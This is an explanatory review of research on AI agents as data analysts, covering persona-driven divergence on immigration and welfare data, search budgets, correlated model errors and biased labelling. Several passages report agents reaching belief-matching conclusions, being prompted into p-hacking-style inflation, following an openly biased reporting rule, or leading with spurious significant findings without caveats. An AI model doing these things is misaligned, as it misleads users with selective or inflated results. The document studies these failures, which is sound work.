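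The anti-immigration persona, for example, was a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws, worried about the cost to welfare systems, and thought existing evidence showed that public support for redistribution was falling. The pro-immigration persona held the opposite views. Both had the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, using their best statistical judgement.

Each analyst ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code for ten rounds. In each round it fitted ten regressions, recorded the results and decided what to try next. It then chose one of its 100 regressions as the main finding. The researchers ran 20 analysts per persona on each question, 160 in all, and kept the 137 whose final analysis passed review by an AI. One immigration run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

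On immigration, the average estimates of the two camps differed by 0.020. For each percentage point added to the immigrant share of the population, the pro-immigration analysts' estimate of the change in support for welfare was therefore 2 percentage points higher. Analysts with a favourable view of coffee found it healthier than those with an unfavourable view did. Believers found larger effects of social media and gut bacteria than sceptics did.

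Miao and colleagues compare the immigration gap with one of 0.028 among 42 human teams, and report that the AI analysts reproduced 72% of it. The human figure is an unreliable benchmark because it comes from the disputed data of Borjas and Breznau, and because Miao and colleagues classed a human team as anti-immigration if it had said beforehand that it believed the hypothesis that immigration erodes support for welfare. A team can believe that and still favour more immigration. The AI personas, by contrast, combined a political position with a matching view of the evidence.

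The AI camps also differed more than the human camps in the statistical significance of their results, even though their estimates were closer together. The average z-statistic (an estimate divided by its standard error, conventionally significant beyond about ±2) differed by 5.7 between the AI camps and by 0.6 between the human camps. A reader who looked only at significance would therefore have seen a sharper conflict between the AI camps than between the human ones.

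The gap of 0.008 on the shuffled immigration data, mentioned earlier, can only have come from the analysts' choices.

### From the first round to the final report

Human teams usually submit only their final analyses, so an observer can't see when two camps part ways. The AI analysts logged every regression, which allowed Miao and colleagues to split the final gap into stages. If G₁ is the gap between the two personas' average estimates in round 1, G₁₀ the gap in round 10 and G the gap between the final reports, then

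G = G₁ + (G₁₀ − G₁) + (G − G₁₀).

The first bracket measures exploration, which is how far the two camps drift towards different kinds of regression. The second measures selection, which is how much more the two camps' chosen results differ than their last-round regressions do. G₁ was close to zero on all four questions. On each question, the gap then widened substantially over the rounds, and again when the analysts chose what to report.

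The calculation probably understates selection because analysts could choose a regression from any round, and the early rounds had smaller gaps. If they had picked at random from all 100, the final gap would have been smaller than G₁₀, making the second bracket negative.

The analysts' notes show how exploration can go wrong without an obvious error. Two analysts ran a simple regression that pooled all the countries, and both found that more immigration went with slightly less support for welfare. The anti-immigration analyst recorded a consistent negative effect. The pro-immigration analyst suspected that other differences between the countries explained the result and decided to compare each country only with itself over time. Many economists would share that suspicion, but the anti-immigration analyst had the same grounds for it and did not act on them.

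The analysts also may not have known which choices would help their side. Across the 4,392 analyses described earlier, comparing each country with itself made a positive estimate somewhat less likely. The pro-immigration analyst's objection therefore favored a method that, on average, worked against its view. But an analyst with ten rounds can abandon such a method and try another.

Pro- and anti-immigration analysts did tend to make different analytic choices. Regressions that measured immigration by the number of immigrants already in the country mostly gave negative estimates, while those using the yearly flow tended to give positive ones. The odds that a regression used flows were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration analysts as for anti-immigration analysts. Across all the recorded choices, the more positive the results a choice tended to give, the more pro-immigration analysts favoured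 it (a rank correlation of 0.72).

### Why belief mattered in one experiment and hardly in the other

A stated belief changed results only modestly in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, but Miao and colleagues, whose design differed in several ways, found that belief alone could produce opposite conclusions.

| | Bertran and colleagues | Miao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | the hypothesis is probably false, or true | a wider political or scientific position |
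| Reminders | none | one at the start of each round |
| Search | as much as the analyst sees fit | 100 regressions, one of them reported |
| Estimand | fixed | free |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, two Qwen models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Harness | a common research harness | Claude Code |
| Main outcome | verdicts and p-values | estimates |

The two camps still diverged when Miao and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with one prescribed policy question and one prescribed measure of immigration. The gap is therefore not explained by the analysts' freedom to choose the estimand, which in the original experiment let them pick among six policy questions and several measures of immigration. Claude Code is not the explanation either, since GPT-5.4 in Codex produced similar gaps, as mentioned earlier.

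The strength of the belief is harder to judge, because nobody has varied it while holding the rest of the design fixed. Miao and colleagues gave their analysts a whole political outlook and encouraged them to trust their own judgement about which findings were credible, which may have made it easier to pick a result that suited that outlook at the end. But the sceptical persona in the other experiment was also strong, since it expected to disprove the hypothesis unless the data were overwhelming.

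The evidence is strongest for the search budget. After ten regressions, analysts with opposite beliefs produced nearly identical results on all four questions, which fits the modest effect that Bertran and colleagues found. Their results diverged only as they saw results, reacted to them and tried again. An analyst choosing one regression to report from 100 also has far more options than one that runs a handful. But each round added ten regressions and a reminder of the persona's perspective, so the search, the reminders or both could have widened the gap.

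### The same personas in newer models

Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with three models, keeping the personas, the reminders and the 100 regressions. They ran 20 analysts per persona on each model and, like Miao and colleagues, kept only the results that passed an AI review. The table shows how often the remaining analysts reported a significant result in the direction of their assigned belief. It also shows the average z-statistic of the anti-immigration analysts minus that of the pro-immigration analysts, which is negative when results followed beliefs.

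| Model | Significant in the direction of the belief (95% interval) | Difference in average z (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% (42 to 75) | −4.5 (−5.3 to −3.7) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% (0 to 9) | +0.4 (+0.1 to +0.8) |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0% (0 to 10) | +0.2 (0.0 to +0.5) |

The original result held up well with the original model, Sonnet 4.6. Of the 18 usable anti-immigration analyses, 13 found a significant negative effect, and a little under half of the pro-immigration ones found a significant positive effect. But with Sonnet 5.5, none of the 40 analysts reported a significant result that matched its belief.

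Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5.5 had the same harness, prompts and search budget, so the difference in their results must come from the change of model. A large search budget and ten reminders therefore produce a gap only in a model that tends to follow the persona. Codex is unlikely to be why GPT-6-Luna's gap disappeared, because the older GPT-5.4 also ran in Codex and had a gap.

Stricter statistics could explain part of the drop in significant results. In a related set of sessions on the same data, nearly all of the 811 analyses GPT-6-Luna logged accounted for people in the same country sharing one immigration figure, which usually gives larger standard errors and fewer significant results. However, larger standard errors can't explain the differences in z. They would shrink a negative difference towards zero but not make it positive, and the newer models' results, if anything, leaned slightly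 against the assigned belief.

Gunsilius and colleagues also found that the data file Miao and colleagues had distributed assigned some respondents to the wrong country. They suspect that the error arose when the file was prepared for release, after the original analysis, and they rebuilt the file from the original surveys. The error makes little difference here. Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 3.8 on the faulty file and 4.5 on the corrected one, and a smaller set of runs with the two newer models on the faulty file also produced no significant results in the direction of the belief.

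They suggest that the latest models have become robust to such personas. That is a fair reading of the immigration results, but those results cover only two models and one question, and immigration probably has little effect on support for welfare. Nobody has repeated the coffee, social media or gut bacteria experiments with the newer models. In Allen and Peterson's simulated hospital mergers, by contrast, newer models shifted further when the prompt hinted at a desired answer. The two experiments may differ because a hint about what the user wants to hear is closer to an instruction than a persona's political views are.

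These results complicate any attempt to say whether the prompt or the model matters more. The immigration personas had a large effect on Sonnet 4.6 and no effect on Sonnet 5.5. In terms of the earlier variance decomposition, much of the variation comes from the interaction between model and prompt.

### Asking for a result

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested direct requests in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* According to Miao and colleagues' summary, estimates shifted only modestly under standard wording or wording that favoured one direction, but explicit prompting could "jailbreak" the agents, or get around their safeguards, so that they inflated their estimates much as a p-hacker would. This suggests that the agents had some resistance, but that a determined user could overcome it through prompting alone.

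An instruction to favour a hypothesis can also change the verdict while barely changing the estimates. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes a further condition of the immigration experiment, in which Claude Code and Codex had to choose, among defensible approaches, the result that best fitted the hypothesis, which predicted negative estimates. The share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0% in Claude Code and from 23.4% to 24.7% in Codex, with overlapping confidence intervals for both agents.

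The agents changed how they drew a conclusion from these numbers. In five of 20 runs, compared with one of 20 under the default prompt, Codex counted the hypothesis as supported if either the stock or the flow of immigrants had a significant negative effect. This rule gives the hypothesis two ways to be supported without loosening the test for either measure. In Claude Code, the instruction affected only the verdict. A blog post, *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), reports that support rose from 10% to 90% of verdicts but doesn't name the agent. The 10% matches Claude Code's two in 20 under default instructions, but the 90% is second-hand.

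Some models will follow an openly biased procedure if a user spells it out. Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna, the same model that had ignored the political personas, a menu of 108 regressions on the immigration data. Under one rule, the agent had to report a regression named in advance if it was significant in the client's preferred direction, and otherwise report the most favourable alternative on the menu. GPT-6-Luna followed its assigned rule in every one of hundreds of runs on different subsamples.

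Other models decline much milder requests. Gunsilius and colleagues also gave agents a survey of 410 fast-food restaurants, taken before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage, and asked them to lead with the most statistically compelling finding. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to do that in 97% of about 3,000 runs on subsamples of the data. In about 90% of the runs, it reported the analysis it had chosen on the full data. GPT-6-Luna declined three times in 3,000 runs, and GPT-6.1-Sol never did. GPT-6.1-Sol was about twice as likely to report its original analysis when that analysis looked at least as significant on the subsample as on the full data than when it looked less significant.

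Sonnet declined just as often when the researchers disguised the data, even though it named the study's original authors in fewer sessions (11%, down from 19%). This suggests that recognising the data was not the main reason it declined.

### What ordinary wording is likely to do

Most users will never assign a persona or dictate a biased rule. They are more likely to ask for something useful, such as a compelling finding. Gunsilius and colleagues asked models for one from simulated employment trials. The programme had no effect, yet the models often led with a significant finding. The models also differed in whether they warned the reader in the first 800 characters of the report.

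| Model | Led with a significant finding | Of those, opened by saying that the finding fails | Of those, gave no concrete reason for doubt in the opening | Significant finding with no such reason, as a share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 1% | 85% | 83% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 18% | 70% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 54% | 35% | 19% |

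A finding "fails" here if, for example, the report says it does not survive a correction for the number of tests. When the request is worded identically, a reader who stops after the opening paragraph would come away with a false discovery about four times as often from GPT-6-Luna as from Opus 5.5. The request asked the analyst to discuss the finding's exploratory nature, but calling a result exploratory did not alone count as a reason for doubt.

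Mentioning an opinion in a single request probably does much less. The enthusiastic persona had little effect on p-values, opposed beliefs made almost no difference in the first round of regressions, and the beliefs had no effect on the two newer models that researchers tested on the immigration question. With either of those models, a user who says "I think immigration erodes support for welfare" before asking a neutral question should expect much the same estimate as a user who says the opposite. The opinion could still affect the estimate from an older model that runs many regressions and picks one.

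But a neutral question doesn't remove a model's own bias towards significant results. In another test by Gunsilius and colleagues, the user worked with groups that favoured more open immigration and asked what the survey data "actually say" about immigration's effect on support for social programmes. GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search for results, but it was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its original analysis again when that analysis gave a significant result.

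Long conversations are a greater worry than a single remark. Bertran and colleagues expect conclusions to shift substantially when a user repeatedly encourages the model by questioning every unwelcome result and accepting every welcome one. The ten rounds in the experiment by Miao and colleagues resemble such a conversation, except that the analyst was reacting to its own results. None of these experiments included a person who replied to results as they came in, so they don't show how far the newer models would yield to one.

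The likely damage also depends on which part of the report the user relies on. When Claude Code and Codex were told to favour the hypothesis, their estimates hardly changed, so a user who checked the estimates would have been misled less than one who read only the verdict. Checking the estimate helps less when the request leaves the outcome open. A user who asks for the most interesting finding in a dataset may not see that as pressure, but the analyst can then choose among dozens of estimates and may have reported one because it happened to be significant.

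## How the range of AI analyses compares with the human range

AI analysts that share a distorting habit will agree on the distorted result, however many of them there are, so a user who takes their agreement as a sign that the conclusion is right may be misled. It is therefore useful to check how much of the human range of methods AI analysts cover and how often different models make the same mistakes.

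### The futures-market task, run 158 times

Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, gave GPT-5.2 the same instructions as the 164 human finance teams and collected 158 complete analyses. A confidentiality agreement with the exchange kept them from showing the 720 million trade records to an outside model, so GPT-5.2 could not look through the data as a human team would. It worked from a description of the data, with variable definitions and ten sample lines, and wrote a program that the researchers ran on their own computers. If the program crashed or left a result missing, the model received the error message and could revise its code up to eight times.

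The model's training data may have included text about the human study. Huang and colleagues gave the model the first halves of several paragraphs from the published paper, and it could not reproduce the rest. Such text could still have been in the training data, but it would more likely have made the model's choices resemble the human ones.

Each analysis estimated the average yearly change in six quantities. Four of them concern clients, the investors for whom members of the exchange trade.

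| Quantity | Median, GPT-5.2 (% a year) | Median, humans | Interquartile range, GPT-5.2 | Interquartile range, humans | Anderson–Darling statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.2 | −1.1 | 4.2 | 6.7 | 11.6 |
| Realised spread | −0.2 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.7 | −3.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 73.5 |
| Clients' realised spread | −0.8 | +0.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
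| Clients' use of market orders | +0.5 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 52.0 |
| Clients' trading revenue | +1.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 21.4 | 14.2 |

The Anderson–Darling test compares whole distributions, including their tails, and a larger statistic means a clearer difference. The human and AI estimates differ significantly for every quantity except the realised spread. The statistic is largest for two of the simplest questions, where the data directly label the relevant trades. For clients' share of volume, the medians are close, but half of GPT-5.2's estimates lie within a tenth of a point of one another, while the human estimates are more spread out.

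Huang and colleagues describe the AI estimates as generally less dispersed than the human ones. The interquartile range is narrower for the AI estimates on only three of the six quantities. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile fits their description better, since it is narrower for GPT-5.2 on five of the six. For market efficiency, it is 7.5 points for GPT-5.2 and 27.3 for the human teams, and for clients' trading revenue, it is 11.5 and 248.5. GPT-5.2 rarely produced estimates as extreme as those some human teams reported.

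The exception is market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. In a tenth of GPT-5.2's estimates, clients' use of them grew by 120% a year or more. The field that identifies these orders only became available in November 2009, as the instructions stated. These high estimates may be due to programs that counted all earlier trades as not using market orders, which would create a large artificial rise.

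### The choices behind the difference

To find the forks responsible, Huang and colleagues matched every analysis to the nearest path in a multiverse built for the human study. For market efficiency, that multiverse has seven forks and 1,440 paths. The human teams had reported their choices in a survey, and a separate GPT-5.2 session identified the AI analysts' choices from their code.

| Choice | Efficiency: humans | Efficiency: GPT-5.2 | Clients' share of volume: humans | Clients' share of volume: GPT-5.2 |
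|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend from a regression | 36% | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Trend from average relative changes | 58% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Daily figures | 32% | 1% | 37% | 3% |
| Monthly figures | 23% | 24% | 21% | 82% |
| Annual figures | 45% | 75% | 41% | 15% |
| Outliers removed or capped | 34% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Opening and closing periods removed | 24% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Some days excluded, such as settlement weeks | 16% | 1% | 16% | 1% |

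The two ways of estimating a trend can give different answers. Suppose a quantity is 100 in the first year, 50 in the second and 100 in the third. Fitting a straight line through the three values by regression shows no trend. Averaging the relative changes, −50% and +100%, gives growth of 25% a year.

Huang and colleagues score each option by multiplying its effect on the median estimate by the difference in how often humans and GPT-5.2 chose it. For efficiency, the two main ways of estimating a trend score 1.4 and 1.6, and no other option exceeds 0.5. Sampling frequency matters most for the spread, because some human analyses that used daily figures produced extremely low estimates. They score each option separately, so an option's score can include the effect of another option that is usually chosen with it.

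The explanation also fits the matched estimates better than the ones the analysts reported. The human and AI medians for efficiency differ by less than one point in the original results (−1.1 and −0.2) but by more than eight points after matching (−4.8 and +3.5). GPT-5.2's interquartile range is smaller than the human one for only three of the six quantities before matching, but for all six after. Matching leaves out anything the listed forks don't cover, which evidently includes much of what affected the original estimates.

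Some of GPT-5.2's habits may come from the set-up. The model couldn't see the data and so couldn't notice outliers, which means that keeping every record may have been a reasonable, cautious choice. The prompt also required it to process the files and compute its measures month by month, which could explain why it so often used monthly figures for clients' share of volume.

Huang and colleagues report that other OpenAI models chose similar paths. They pooled 620 analyses of market efficiency by o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. None of these treated outliers, and only one removed the opening and closing periods. The choice of trend model varied more. Of the 462 analyses by models other than GPT-5.2, 62% used a regression and 37% used relative changes. The older models were therefore much closer than GPT-5.2 to the human mix on the choice that affected the median most.

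### When a departure from human practice is an improvement

Huang and colleagues call any systematic departure from the human results an "AI error", but take no position on whether the humans or the models are right. Their example of a beneficial departure is that the AI results lack the extreme negative estimates found among the human results. They attribute those estimates to a bias introduced when human teams averaged daily relative changes and then compounded them into a yearly rate. In the matched data, some of the estimates are below −100,000% a year, although a positive quantity can't fall by more than 100%. GPT-5.2 never averaged relative changes, so it avoided the problem. Menkveld, in a blog post also called *AI "Errors"*, describes this as a benevolent error and acknowledges that using human results as the gold standard is debatable.

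GPT-5.2 was also compared with eight human teams that ranked in the top quarter for credentials, reproducible code and peer ratings. These teams' medians were close to those of all the human teams, which suggests that poor human work doesn't explain the gap. None of the eight had a matched estimate for efficiency below −26% a year. This fits with the extreme tail being a fault worth avoiding, but with so few teams, the lack of extreme estimates could easily be luck.

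O'Donovan (2026), in discussion slides on *AI "Errors"*, argues that when the right answer is unknown, a gap between human and AI results could be due to the AI, the humans or a vaguely worded question. O'Donovan would reserve "error" for clear mistakes, such as faulty code or wrong units, and call a different but defensible choice a "divergence". By that standard, the extraordinary growth in market orders is probably an error, while GPT-5.2's tendency to use regressions is a divergence.

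O'Donovan also points out that the study compares repeated runs of one model with analyses by many people. A closer human equivalent of the 158 runs would be one researcher repeating the analysis on different days, so GPT-5.2's narrower spread partly results from the study's design. The slides suggest adding models from other developers, including Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

Another objection is that few researchers use AI by giving it one long prompt with no discussion. The human teams also had to write a paper, which forced them to justify their choices. O'Donovan proposes testing a checklist that mentions outliers and sampling frequency, or a prompt that asks for several plausible approaches. Until someone runs these tests, we can't tell how much of the narrow range of AI analyses comes from the model and how much from the prompt.

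### Overlap with human methods in other experiments

The 150 Claude analysts in Gao and Xiao's trading experiment could inspect their data, but they all still estimated trends by regression. None used relative changes, the method that 58% of the human finance teams had preferred. Data access and a different developer were evidently not enough to make AI analysts choose that method. Gao and Xiao suspect that their instructions favoured regression by asking for an average yearly change and a test against no change. But the human teams worked from a similar request and mostly chose relative changes, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

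On the immigration question, Miao and colleagues found much more overlap. About 80% of 897 human specifications used a type of statistical model that their AI analysts also used. This is a generous measure, because two specifications can use the same type of model but different countries, policy questions and control variables. The AI analysts never tried the types of model used in the remaining fifth or so, even though they fitted about 6,000 regressions.

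The human results also spread further. Miao and colleagues found that 13.5% of the human z-statistics fell outside the range containing the central 95% of the AI analysts' z-statistics. They see this as a sign that the human teams reported selectively. But the same excess would appear if the AI analysts had left out some reasonable methods that people use, and the comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

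Alizadeh and colleagues made a more detailed comparison on the same question, using 174 possible decisions, such as including a particular country or control variable. For each pair of regressions, they divided the number of decisions found in both by the number found in at least one. A value of 1 means the two regressions match on all 174 decisions.

| Pair of regressions | Median overlap |
|---|---|
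| two human | about 0.45 |
| two by Claude Code | about 0.45 |
| two by Codex | 0.70 |
| one human, one by Claude Code | 0.38 |
| one human, one by Codex | 0.45 |
| one by Claude Code, one by Codex | 0.55 |

By this measure, Claude Code's methods varied about as much as the human teams' did, while Codex's varied less. The two agents' methods resembled each other more than either resembled the humans'. No AI regression matched any of the 342 human regressions on all 174 decisions.

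The agents used some of the human teams' methods less often and added others. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern European countries, compared with 10% of Claude Code runs and 5% of Codex runs. Claude Code usually included both the stock and the flow of immigrants as main variables, which none of the 342 human regressions did.

Analyses could use varied methods and still reach similar results. On average, 19% of a human team's estimates were significantly positive, compared with 16% for a Codex run and 4% for a Claude Code run.

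The prompts probably explain much of the difference between these experiments and the finance ones. Huang and colleagues, like Gao and Xiao, collected one estimate per question from each run. Alizadeh and colleagues counted every regression, including robustness checks. Miao and colleagues also counted every regression, and required their analysts to vary seven kinds of choice across 100 regressions. An agent may therefore be able to use many of the methods that humans use, but use only a few of them when it has to give one answer, as when a user asks for a single report.

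Personas can also widen the range, so Miao and colleagues pooled analysts with opposing and neutral personas. This may work less well with newer models, two of which barely responded to the same personas.

Giving an agent a persona also doesn't necessarily reproduce human variety. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave their agents a persona that believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, Claude Code tended to include more countries and Codex tended to fit more elaborate models, though no single change was clearly larger than chance would produce. The average estimate hardly moved for either agent, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. The agents' changes in method also didn't reliably match the choices that distinguish anti-immigration human teams from neutral ones.

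### How many independent analysts is a group worth?

Suppose k analysts estimate the same quantity, each with an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two analysts have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is then

(σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)r).

The average of n fully independent analysts would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent analysts:

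n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With five analysts and a correlation of 0.6, the effective number of independent analysts is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more analysts helps very little, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 1.7 here.

| Error correlation | 5 analysts | 20 analysts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
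| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Comparing analysts with one another is not enough to measure r, because an error here means a departure from the right answer. The formula also doesn't apply neatly when a question has two right answers, as with trading volume, which can be measured in dollars or in shares. Most measurements of r therefore come from simpler tasks with an answer key or human labels.

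*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined two large sets of multiple-choice results. In one set, covering 71 models, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other, covering 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. The study also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared their ratings with human ones. On this task, the errors of two typical models had a correlation of about 0.65, close to the 0.6 in the worked example.

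Both this study and Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so Goel and colleagues subtracted the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

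One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Kim and colleagues likewise found that the pattern remained after they accounted for shared developers and, where they knew it, shared architecture.

Some of this rise may come from the tests. When an answer key is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer, and such questions make up a larger share of a model's apparent errors as it improves. Goel and colleagues found only a slight increase in similarity on harder questions, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the trend. Both studies used models that are now old, and the 2026 measurements come from tasks too different to show whether the trend has continued.

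Those newer measurements still show substantial shared error. Several concern AI judges, models that grade or label material. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average error correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, and 21 judges in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, were equivalent to 2.6.

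Mixing model families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. By the formula, five judges from one family would be worth 1.6 independent judges, and five from different families would be worth 2.1.

Correlations are even stronger in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, so the three models together were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, and correlations for both people and models would be higher on questions with more surprising outcomes.

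A majority vote can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer and could outvote the models that were right. But in *SynthAVE*, the voting panel did better than any of its members.

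These correlations don't apply directly to data analysis, which involves many choices instead of one answer. To measure r for complete analyses, researchers could compare different models' errors on data with planted effects, such as the simulated hospital mergers. The OpenAI models already give some reason for concern, because if outliers distort the estimate of market efficiency, they distort it in all 620 analyses, and a large majority doesn't guard against that error.

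Agreement is stronger evidence when the analysts used different methods, as the Claude analysts in the trading experiment did for the quoted spread. The Codex analysts' agreement about trading volume is weaker evidence because nearly all of them counted shares.

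## When a model only labels the data and the statistics are fixed

The AI analysts described so far chose their own measures and statistics. Many researchers instead use a model only to label each text, for example as a complaint or not, and then compute an estimate from the labels with their own code. If the texts, instructions and code stay the same, any difference between the estimates from two models must come from their labels.

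### How labelling errors reach the estimate

Suppose the chain of shops wants to know whether the new layout leads to more complaints. It has 500 customer comments from branches with the new layout and 500 from branches with the old one. A careful human reader would find 200 complaints in the first group and 150 in the second. (These figures are invented too.)

Labellers A and B each miss 100 complaints and make no other mistakes. A misses 90 complaints about the new layout and 10 about the old, perhaps because it labels complaints like "where has the bread gone?" as questions. B misses 10 about the new layout and 90 about the old. Labeller C has a 15% chance of getting any comment wrong, whichever branch it came from.

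| Labeller | Accuracy | Complaints found, new layout | Complaints found, old layout | Estimated effect of the new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful human | 100% | 200 (40%) | 150 (30%) | +10 points |
| A | 90% | 110 (22%) | 140 (28%) | −6 points |
| B | 90% | 190 (38%) | 60 (12%) | +26 points |
| C | 85% | 215 (43%) | 180 (36%) | +7 points |

Models A and B label the data equally accurately, but the analysis shows that the layout reduces complaints when it uses A's labels and increases them by more than twice the true amount when it uses B's. Both results are statistically significant. Model C makes 50% more labeling mistakes than A or B, but its labels produce the estimate closest to the truth.

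Let X be 1 for the new layout and 0 for the old, and let e be the labelling error, the model's label minus the true one. A regression of the model's labels on X gives

estimated effect = true effect + Cov(X, e) / Var(X).

With two groups, the last term is the average error in the new-layout group minus the average error in the old-layout group. For A, that is −18 − (−2) = −16 points, which turns +10 into −6. For B, it is +16. Accuracy doesn't capture this bias because it counts errors regardless of which group they fall in. The estimate can be biased even when the errors average zero. In an example from *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a model scores one group slightly too high and the other too low by the same amount, and the estimate is off by the full difference between the two errors.

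C's random errors don't fully cancel out of the comparison the way an identical error in every text would. C can miss only real complaints and wrongly flag only other comments, so it loses more complaints in the group that has more. With a 15% error rate, the measured difference between the groups is 1 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.7 times the true difference.

According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), even a labeller with 95% accuracy can cause arbitrary bias if its errors are correlated with the variables under study. For a yes-or-no label and two groups of equal size, however, errors in 5% of the labels can change the difference between the groups by at most 10 percentage points. That would still be enough to erase the whole effect in the shop example. The same arithmetic applies to a model that grades the behaviour of AI systems, if it is more lenient towards some of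 them.

### Equal accuracy, different estimates

Two models that each answer 70% of a test correctly could disagree on none of the questions or on as many as 60% of them. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) measured how often models of comparable accuracy disagree. On MMLU-Pro, a general test of 12,032 multiple-choice questions, pairs of these models disagreed on 16% to 66% of the questions. On GPQA, a set of 448 expert-level science questions, the range was 17% to 65%. Even among models that scored above 60%, disagreement reached 38% on MMLU-Pro and 32% on GPQA. Models share more wrong answers than chance would produce, as the previous section described, but they evidently differ on enough questions for the choice of model to matter.

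Yang and Wang had eight models relabel the texts from two published studies, then reran the original analyses. They set the temperature to zero, so run-to-run variation should contribute little to differences between the models' results.

One study was a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils in the United States. Scores by trained human raters gave an effect of 0.44 on argumentative essays in social studies. With scores from eight models, the effect ranged from 0.19 (Olmo-3-7B) to 0.35 (Gemma-3-27B), which is 84% larger. All eight estimates were positive and significant, so nobody would have concluded that the programme failed. But all eight were also below the human figure, so averaging them would not have recovered it. Picking the model that agreed best with the human raters would not have helped much either. The scores of gpt-oss-120B had the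 highest correlation with the human scores (0.73) but gave a smaller effect than those of Gemma-3-27B, which had a correlation of 0.65.

The other study examined economic news on Russia's largest state-owned television network. When human crowdworkers labeled the news, the network appeared about 24 percentage points more likely to link Russian officials to good news than to bad. Labels from some models, including gpt-oss-120B, reproduced this result, but labels from Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B reversed it, which would mean that the network tended to blame officials for bad news. Gemma-3-27B and gpt-oss-120B gave different labels to half of the news items.

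Gemma-3-27B came closest to the human estimate in the literacy trial but got the opposite sign in the news study. Validating the model on essays would not have warned a researcher about the sign reversal.

### Thirteen scores for 1,946 earnings calls

In an earnings call, a company's managers discuss its results and take questions from financial analysts. For *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) used the managers' answers from 1,946 calls that S&P 500 companies held in 2024. Seven models scored each call on thirteen measures, including sentiment, uncertainty, climate risk, political risk and several aspects of corporate culture. They were inexpensive models of the kind researchers use for large jobs: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 24B, DeepSeek Chat and Qwen 2.5 7B. All had the same prompts and a temperature of zero.

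On average, two models' rankings of the calls had a correlation of only 0.52. Boustanifar and Mansouri also split the variance of the scores into differences between calls (34% on average), constant differences between models (33%), and a remainder that covers models reacting differently to the same call (32%). These shares varied widely between measures.

Finally, they ran the same regression with each model's scores to see whether a call's score was associated with an unusual movement in the company's share price over the next two days. Each effect in the table is the change in return, in percentage points, associated with a score one standard deviation higher.

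| Measure | Average rank correlation | Variance from calls | Variance from models | Remainder | Estimated effect on the share price | Models with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.85 | 74% | 10% | 16% | +0.9 to +1.4 | 7 of 7 |
| Uncertainty | 0.64 | 21% | 62% | 17% | −1.1 to −0.4 | 7 of 7 |
| Climate risk | 0.58 | 59% | 10% | 31% | −0.4 to +0.2 | 1 of 7 |
| Management clarity | 0.53 | 26% | 29% | 45% | −0.1 to +0.3 | 1 of 7 |
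| Specificity ratio | 0.23 | 4% | 68% | 28% | −0.1 to +0.4 | 2 of 7 |

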